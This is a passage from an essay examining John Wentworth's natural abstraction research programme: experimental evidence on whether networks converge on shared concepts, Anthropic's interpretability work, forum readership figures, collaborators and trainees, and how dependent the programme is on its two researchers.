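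The best evidence against convergence from the same year is about very small networks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues studied networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers used the standard training method to make other networks draw the same pictures. The two kinds of network produced nearly identical pictures but worked differently inside. Changing one connection in the bred skull network could open the mouth or close an eye, while similar changes in the trained network usually distorted the whole face.

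So two systems can behave the same way while only one has anything resembling the concept of a mouth. But the networks had only one picture to reproduce, and representing the mouth separately helps little with a single isolated skull. It would help much more with millions of faces whose mouths are open or closed, so the experiment leaves open whether networks trained on rich data would learn natural concepts.

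In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise simply because networks get larger. To correct for this, they compared each score with those they got after randomly shuffling which items belonged together. Much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but the agreement about which items are close neighbours survived. This is the form of convergence that Huh and colleagues mainly measured, though it is more modest than convergence on a shared model of reality.

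Together, these results make it quite likely that capable networks trained on similar data represent the same things as alike. None of the four teams tested whether the shared features are natural latents, so they could all be right about convergence even if Wentworth's mathematics describes something else.

### What a company team could do

Interpretability researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closer to the editor that Wentworth and Lorell had wanted. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) described the results of their search for concepts inside Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models.

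They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. The largest dictionary had about 34 million items, which they called features. One feature was active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up in English, Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and when the model was given a picture of it, though the team had trained the dictionary only on text. When they turned the feature up far beyond its normal level, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

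The next year, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) followed chains of features through a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Largely the same features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite in all three languages, while separate features represented the language of the reply. When the researchers replaced "small" with "hot" inside the model, it answered with the opposite of hot.

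| | Wentworth and Lorell | Huh and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Four | More than 20 named authors |
| Networks they could open | A small digit network and a standard image generator | Dozens of public models | Their employer's commercial model |
| Main experiment | Edit a picture through natural latents | Compare how the models group pictures and captions | Find millions of features and change some of them |
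| Where the work appeared | LessWrong | A machine learning conference | The team's own website |

Anthropic's researchers published both papers on their own website, where they can also post updates and unfinished results. Wentworth also publishes outside journals, on a forum, so the format can't explain why Anthropic's group has experiments on a commercial model and Wentworth's has an unsuccessful prototype. Anthropic's team had engineers to build the tools, computers to run them, and permission to read the internal activity of a model that outsiders can only send messages to.

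The company's experiments don't settle the natural abstraction hypothesis either. The features depend partly on the size of the dictionary. The smallest of three dictionaries had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had 11. This doesn't contradict Wentworth, who allows for finer and coarser versions of a concept, but it leaves open which version, if any, is the natural one. He has also argued that sparse features are only one kind of pattern in the world and probably far from a complete list. A definition such as the natural latent could help by giving a reason to prefer some features to others, but as far as published work shows, nobody has used it to sort a large dictionary of this kind.

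### Resources or choice?

Wentworth and Lorell lacked resources that a lab has. Wentworth couldn't assign an engineer to the experiments, so work on them paused while he was at workshops. A lab with ten people could have kept two of them on simulations while the others worked on theory.

A lack of computing power limited some projects. In the discussion of the 2024 update, a reader suggested trying natural latents on image models far larger than the task needed, because large networks might represent concepts more cleanly. The reader noted that funding might not cover this and wished researchers had more ways to get large-scale computing. No amount Wentworth could pay would have let him run experiments on Claude's internals.

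However, his own explanation for the delays was mostly different. In the 2022 edition of *The Plan*, he wrote that running and studying an experiment takes a few days, or a couple of weeks at most, much less time than developing new theory. He had learned what he needed for the time being from that year's two experiments, and he went back to the mathematics. This suggests that a shortage of computers or assistants was not his main constraint.

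The main obstacle to the simulation tests was an unsolved problem. Extra computers would have helped very little with the brute-force calculation. An engineer experienced in approximate methods might have helped more, since Wentworth didn't need exact answers and physicists routinely estimate similar averages from random samples. He could have looked for one, or tried rough estimates on a small simulated gearbox himself.

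The delay in comparing trained networks looks much more like a choice. Huh had only three coauthors, and they used models that anyone could download. Their caption test mostly involved running these models on about a thousand examples, which takes far less computing than training a new one. People outside labs can do this kind of research. A forum commenter who is usually critical of agent foundations cited a post whose author had found the same convergence on data unlike anything the models had trained on. The commenter counted it as a reason to fund Wentworth.

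In 2024 Google DeepMind released hundreds of ready-made sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, so outside researchers no longer had to train their own to study those models. Wentworth had a reason not to use them, since he thought the field's focus on language models was a mistake. But he had written in 2021 that finding out which convergence theorems to prove would probably require experiments, and existing networks could have supplied some of that evidence while he waited for a better definition.

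Two people could have run an inexpensive experiment on a dozen public image networks trained without captions. They could have chosen 50 everyday concepts in advance, measured how often the same ones appeared in each network, and checked whether the shared concepts came closer than the others to meeting the natural latent conditions. This would have tested the mathematics as well as the convergence, without requiring a commercial model or a finished theory.

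## Readers, recruits and collaborators

Many of Wentworth's readers could have run an experiment like that. By July 2025 his LessWrong profile, johnswentworth, showed 56,141 karma. But few of those readers have used the theory in their own research, and several who did had first worked with him or joined a training programme.

### Votes, comments and reviews

The table lists some of the main posts in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* index as of February 2026. The last column shows how many reviews users wrote of each post in the site's annual review.

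| Post | Year | Points | Comments | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* | 2024 | 291 | 103 | 0 |
| *Natural Abstractions*, the three-author distillation | 2023 | 246 | 26 | 3 |
| *The Plan*, 2022 edition | 2022 | 239 | 37 | 1 |
| *Alignment By Default* | 2020 | 177 | 101 | 2 |
| Soares's review of Wentworth's research | 2023 | 175 | 18 | 0 |
| *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, announcement | 2021 | 168 | 41 | 1 |
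| *The Plan*, 2023 edition | 2023 | 152 | 40 | 1 |
| *Natural Latents*, first full treatment | 2023 | 131 | 41 | 2 |
| *Natural Latents*, post about the 2025 paper | 2025 | 117 | 20 | 0 |
| *The Lightcone Theorem* | 2023 | 69 | 25 | 0 |
| Post introducing minimal latents | 2022 | 53 | 24 | 0 |

Wentworth's five highest-scoring posts in the index are all plans or arguments in ordinary prose. The top one is a four-minute read comparing his expectations about AI with Yudkowsky's. *The Lightcone Theorem* and the post on minimal latents scored much lower but received nearly as many comments as the distillation, so they seem to have had a small and fairly serious readership.

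Of Wentworth's 20 posts from October 2024 to July 2025, the four about natural abstraction averaged 81 points and the other 16 averaged 184. Technical posts usually get fewer votes because fewer people can judge them. Still, his karma is better evidence of his popularity as an essayist than of interest in his theorems.

Only seven of the 73 posts from before 2025 have any reviews. They have 11 between them, including the three for the distillation.

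Filan's 2022 interview with Wentworth on AXRP has 34 points and one comment on LessWrong, though people who listened elsewhere had little reason to vote there. Only part of the interview is about abstraction. Wentworth also discussed how bacteria find sugar, and why a financial market that nobody can exploit still doesn't behave like a single agent with consistent preferences. When Filan asked how listeners could follow his work, Wentworth suggested using the search bar on LessWrong.

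Wentworth also presented the hypothesis at a summit held by the Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute in Berkeley. His slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, start with billiard balls and electronic circuits. They list numbers that measure how strongly different dimensions of one part of a system vary with another part. The first number is nearly 5,000 times the second, so in that example a single number would capture almost all of the connection between the two parts.

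### Academic neighbours

The 2025 paper has been public for only a year, too short a time to learn much about its academic reach from citations. Academics do work on closely related questions. The online survey's entry on *Natural Abstractions* lists eight outputs, only one of them by Wentworth and Lorell. The others include the paper by Huh and colleagues on whether neural networks converge, and *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, which has 33 authors, many of them well-known cognitive scientists and machine learning researchers.

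These papers show academic interest in the question, but their being on the same list isn't evidence that their authors had read Wentworth. Machine learning researchers had their own reasons to compare trained networks.

In the 2022 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth hoped to write a paper that would interest complex systems researchers in developing the theory. The survey lists two outputs by Fernando Rosas, who works in that field, including a 2025 talk on identifying abstractions, given at an alignment summer school. Wentworth's posts may not be what brought Rosas to the alignment community, though.

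Forum readers sometimes pointed to related academic work. In the comments on *The Plan 2022 Update* (2022), one reader recommended the psychologist J. J. Gibson, who thought that environments contain natural features for perception to pick up. The reader also mentioned Peter Gärdenfors, who represents the meanings of words in spaces with very few dimensions. Both had published these ideas long before Wentworth began his work.

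At the end of 2024 another reader asked Wentworth why he and Lorell had not worked more closely with computational biology or artificial life, where similar questions are central. He replied in the comments on *The Plan* that systems biology was one of the main fields where their tools should apply. He didn't think the fields the reader named had made much progress on putting such theory into practice.

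### How many people built on the theory

*Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* is a written dialogue that Habryka started while evaluating one of Wentworth's applications to the LTFF. It probably dates from 2023, since Wentworth was planning the products that led to the image editor. Habryka asked why he wanted to build products before writing up more of his results. Wentworth answered that he had already written a lot, but that "close to zero" people had usefully built on his technical work and fewer than six had usefully identified technical problems in it.

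Habryka thought six was a respectable number, and wasn't sure the development of quantum mechanics had needed more. He also argued that publishing a proof makes its author's beliefs more reliable. Wentworth agreed in principle and said he often found problems while writing something up, but he could get that benefit without readers. He also worried that the theory would be most dangerous to share if it turned out to be most useful.

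The dialogue shows what a close reader could contribute. Habryka imagined carving Wentworth's social security number into two oak trees. If you left out any one oak, you could still find the number on another, so it would seem to be part of the general concept of an oak. Wentworth replied that the definition should allow you to leave out more than one tree. He added that if you carved the number into enough of the world's oaks, it really would become part of the concept, because people can change which concepts are natural by changing the world.

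More people have contributed since then. Gillen and Harwood found the flaw in the resampling proof in 2025, and in 2026 readers used AI models to improve the bound in Lorell's machine-checked theorem. All of them worked on one precisely stated problem, which suggests that the informality of the early theory discouraged potential contributors as well as critics.

### When one researcher became two

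Lorell was working with Wentworth by 2023. In their first full post on *Natural Latents*, they describe the mathematics as something "we figured out over the past year". Wentworth wrote all his earlier technical pieces in the index alone, and all those since have been joint work.

At the end of 2024 Wentworth estimated that working with Lorell had made him about three times as productive. He didn't explain how he arrived at the figure, and productivity in this kind of research is hard to measure. The timing is at least consistent with a large effect, because natural latents solved the approximation problem that Wentworth had struggled with alone.

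Lorell's role also seems to have grown. He produced both the partial repair of the resampling proof and the later machine-checked proof, so by then he was leading some of the mathematics.

Wentworth thought the further productivity gain he and Lorell needed was plausible, partly because Lorell had already made so much difference. He hoped to get much of the gain from practical feedback on the theory. He expected to rely on a narrower set of people working on narrower projects, whereas a lab manager who had seen a second researcher triple the first one's output would probably try to recruit a third.

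This could be because good collaborators are hard to find, and a third person might add much less than the second. New recruits also need training, which had already taken up a lot of Wentworth's time.

### Apprentices and trainees

In the AXRP interview, Wentworth said that the field's main bottleneck was a shortage of independent researchers who could do useful work. Many people wanted to help but didn't know where to start. He thought the necessary skills were hard to write down, so newcomers learned them best by working closely with someone who had them.

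Wentworth gave an example from his work with an apprentice, probably Aysajan Eziz. While they were doing mathematics, Wentworth asked the apprentice to sketch his mental picture of it, but he didn't have one. Wentworth believes a mathematician should always have a typical example in mind, so he set some exercises and noticed a clear improvement within a week or two.

At the time, Wentworth was also mentoring a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers work on research projects. The team studied modularity, the tendency of evolved organisms and trained networks to consist of fairly separate parts. Its theorists proposed a way to define or predict modularity, others tested the idea on a real neural network, and when it failed the theorists tried again. Wentworth said the work was going extremely well and that they were "turning around real fast".

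The modularity team had the exchange between theory and experiment that Wentworth had wanted for natural abstraction, with enough people to do both at once. He had also chosen modularity partly so that many people could contribute without first solving the foundational problems. Natural abstraction had no comparable entry point in 2022, because its definitions were still changing.

Most of Wentworth's training work that year was for MATS. According to a reader who had followed his teaching there, he told participants to learn as much as they could from real-world examples first, because this was faster than running experiments. In the 2022 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth estimated that his version of the programme saved people at least three years of working through the same early bad ideas. He planned to hand most of the training to others the next year.

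Thomas Larsen, who joined Wentworth's group in summer 2022, similarly estimated that MATS had helped him learn more than three times as fast as he would have on his own. Both men had a stake in believing the programme worked, and neither could observe what would have happened without it. Larsen was a success for the field, but he did not stay in natural abstraction research. He studied under Soares the following winter and later joined the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

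The summer group's work included Larsen's detailed overview of AI safety research and *The Core of the Alignment Problem is...*, an essay he wrote with Jeremy Gillen and another trainee. MATS also supported Lang's proof for the 2023 distillation. Gillen was one of the two people who found the flaw in the resampling proof three years later, so the training eventually produced someone who could check the programme's proofs. But Wentworth couldn't assign him to do so, and Gillen came to the proof through a project at Dovetail.

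### Influence and parallel work

Dovetail is the clearest example of a group taking up the ideas. Its page on the subject, *Convergence of abstractions*, describes Wentworth's programme as one attempt to understand abstraction and recommends the 2023 distillation to newcomers. The Gillen and Harwood project existed because of Wentworth and Lorell's posts and bounty.

Dovetail's wider interest in abstraction shows influence, but the group has its own approach. It wants an algorithmic theory, and it leaves open how far minds can choose their concepts. On its page, the group notes that humans share the concepts "cat" and "pain" but disagree about whether some colours are blue or green and about how "freedom" applies to a particular case. Harwood had been a sceptic, and in November 2024, about a year before he helped find the flaw, he published a post called *Abstractions are not Natural*.

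Thane Ruthenis has been the most persistent of the other LessWrong authors who develop the idea, with nine posts in the index, beginning with *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* in May 2022. In September 2025 he published a four-part plan for building a model of the world that doesn't belong to any agent, and its first part is about hierarchies of abstractions. Wentworth's posts clearly influenced him, since he uses their central term and appears to start from the same question. Five of the eight 2025 posts in the index are his, but none had more than 32 points in February 2026, so his work had a much smaller audience than Wentworth's.

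Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation is closer to the mathematics of natural latents. Roughly, it concerns how to store information about many things so that someone who wants to know about only a few of them has to read as little as possible. For example, it makes sense to store a fact about all dogs once, where anyone interested in a dog will look, and to store each dog's peculiarities separately. Abram Demski, who had vouched for Wentworth's work when the LTFF was considering it in 2021, wrote an account of condensation that made it easier to follow.

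Condensation closely resembles natural latents, but someone asking how to organise information efficiently could easily arrive at it without reading Wentworth. The survey lists the two theories together because they address the same problem. On this evidence, condensation is best treated as parallel work by someone in the same small community.

Factored space models also seem to have developed mainly in parallel with Wentworth's programme. Garrabrant, Eisenstat and four colleagues developed them to relate causes at different levels of detail, such as molecules and temperature. The theory extends Garrabrant's earlier work on causality, which had its own foundations. There was some contact between the two efforts, though. Leon Lang, one of the six authors, had also worked on the 2023 distillation, and Garrabrant had discussed abstraction with Wentworth in person.

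The survey's estimate of one to ten full-time researchers covers this whole area. A count near ten would probably have to include people such as Eisenstat, who are pursuing their own theories. The survey credits only Wentworth and Lorell with work on natural latents.

### How independent the work was

Wentworth had no employer, but he was far from isolated. He valued the shared offices in Berkeley. He had read Yudkowsky's essays at university, about ten years before the AXRP interview, and then followed MIRI's research for several years. He told Filan that he hadn't developed his views completely independently of MIRI.

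In an interview, Wentworth treated his agreement with Garrabrant and Christiano as evidence and called it "convergent evolution". Their starting points differed, and Wentworth's included biology and economics. But he and Garrabrant talked about the subject from time to time, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never met.

An in-person conversation with Yudkowsky also contributed to Wentworth's decision in late 2022 to take corrigibility seriously as a target. Wentworth had doubted that corrigibility was a coherent concept, and had assumed that a system with human values would let people correct it anyway, because people would want it to. Yudkowsky argued that if people value being able to correct a system, anyone who wants to specify human values also has to solve the mathematics of corrigibility.

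Wentworth said this was his takeaway from the discussion, and that Yudkowsky may have meant something else. He then reread MIRI's old results on corrigibility and decided the obstacles they described were less serious than he had thought.

A reader of the 2022 update was surprised that Wentworth hadn't discussed the subject earlier with Yudkowsky or other experts, who "should have been able to change your mind quite easily". The criticism seems fair. Wentworth knew the right people but depended on chance meetings and his own sense of whom to ask. In the same discussion, he said that he and Garrabrant hadn't caught up for a while and he didn't know what Garrabrant had been doing for the last few months.

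In a lab, people working on the same problem would normally meet at least weekly. A colleague who knew MIRI's results might have raised the point about corrigibility the first time Wentworth dismissed it. Wentworth now discusses the mathematics with Lorell daily or almost daily, but two close collaborators can easily share the same blind spots. In December 2024 Wentworth asked LessWrong readers to describe their most valuable casual conversations at conferences, so he was evidently still thinking about how to get more from such meetings.

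### If Wentworth stopped

When a lab's lead researcher leaves, the lab usually still has its other staff, code and budget, and can hire a replacement. Nobody is responsible for replacing a researcher who leaves natural abstraction research. If Wentworth had stopped in 2022, someone else would have had to reconstruct the theory from posts that left out several proofs and most of the experimental details. The distillers needed his help to understand the theory even while he was working on it.

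The programme is less fragile now. Lorell knows the mathematics, has led part of the recent work, and received his own recommendation for funding in 2025. The definitions of natural latents are precise enough for strangers to use, and anyone can run Lorell's proof on a computer. Gillen and Harwood could also continue some of the theory, although they would need funding and might prefer other problems.

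Working for an organisation doesn't guarantee that researchers can continue their work. Wentworth described MIRI as "kind of on ice" in 2022, even though it had an institutional budget and staff who had studied the foundations of agency for years. A company can also move a whole team to other work, while Wentworth and Lorell can stay on the same problem for as long as someone pays them.

If Wentworth and Lorell both stopped now, the newest part of their work would be most at risk of being lost. In the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, they tried to give readers some idea of what the next piece of the theory might look like. They recommended a post on how selection shapes the points where a system's parts meet, but warned that it was not a solid result and probably not the right approach. Their successors would have a list of open problems, but few of the pair's private reasons for preferring one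 approach to another.
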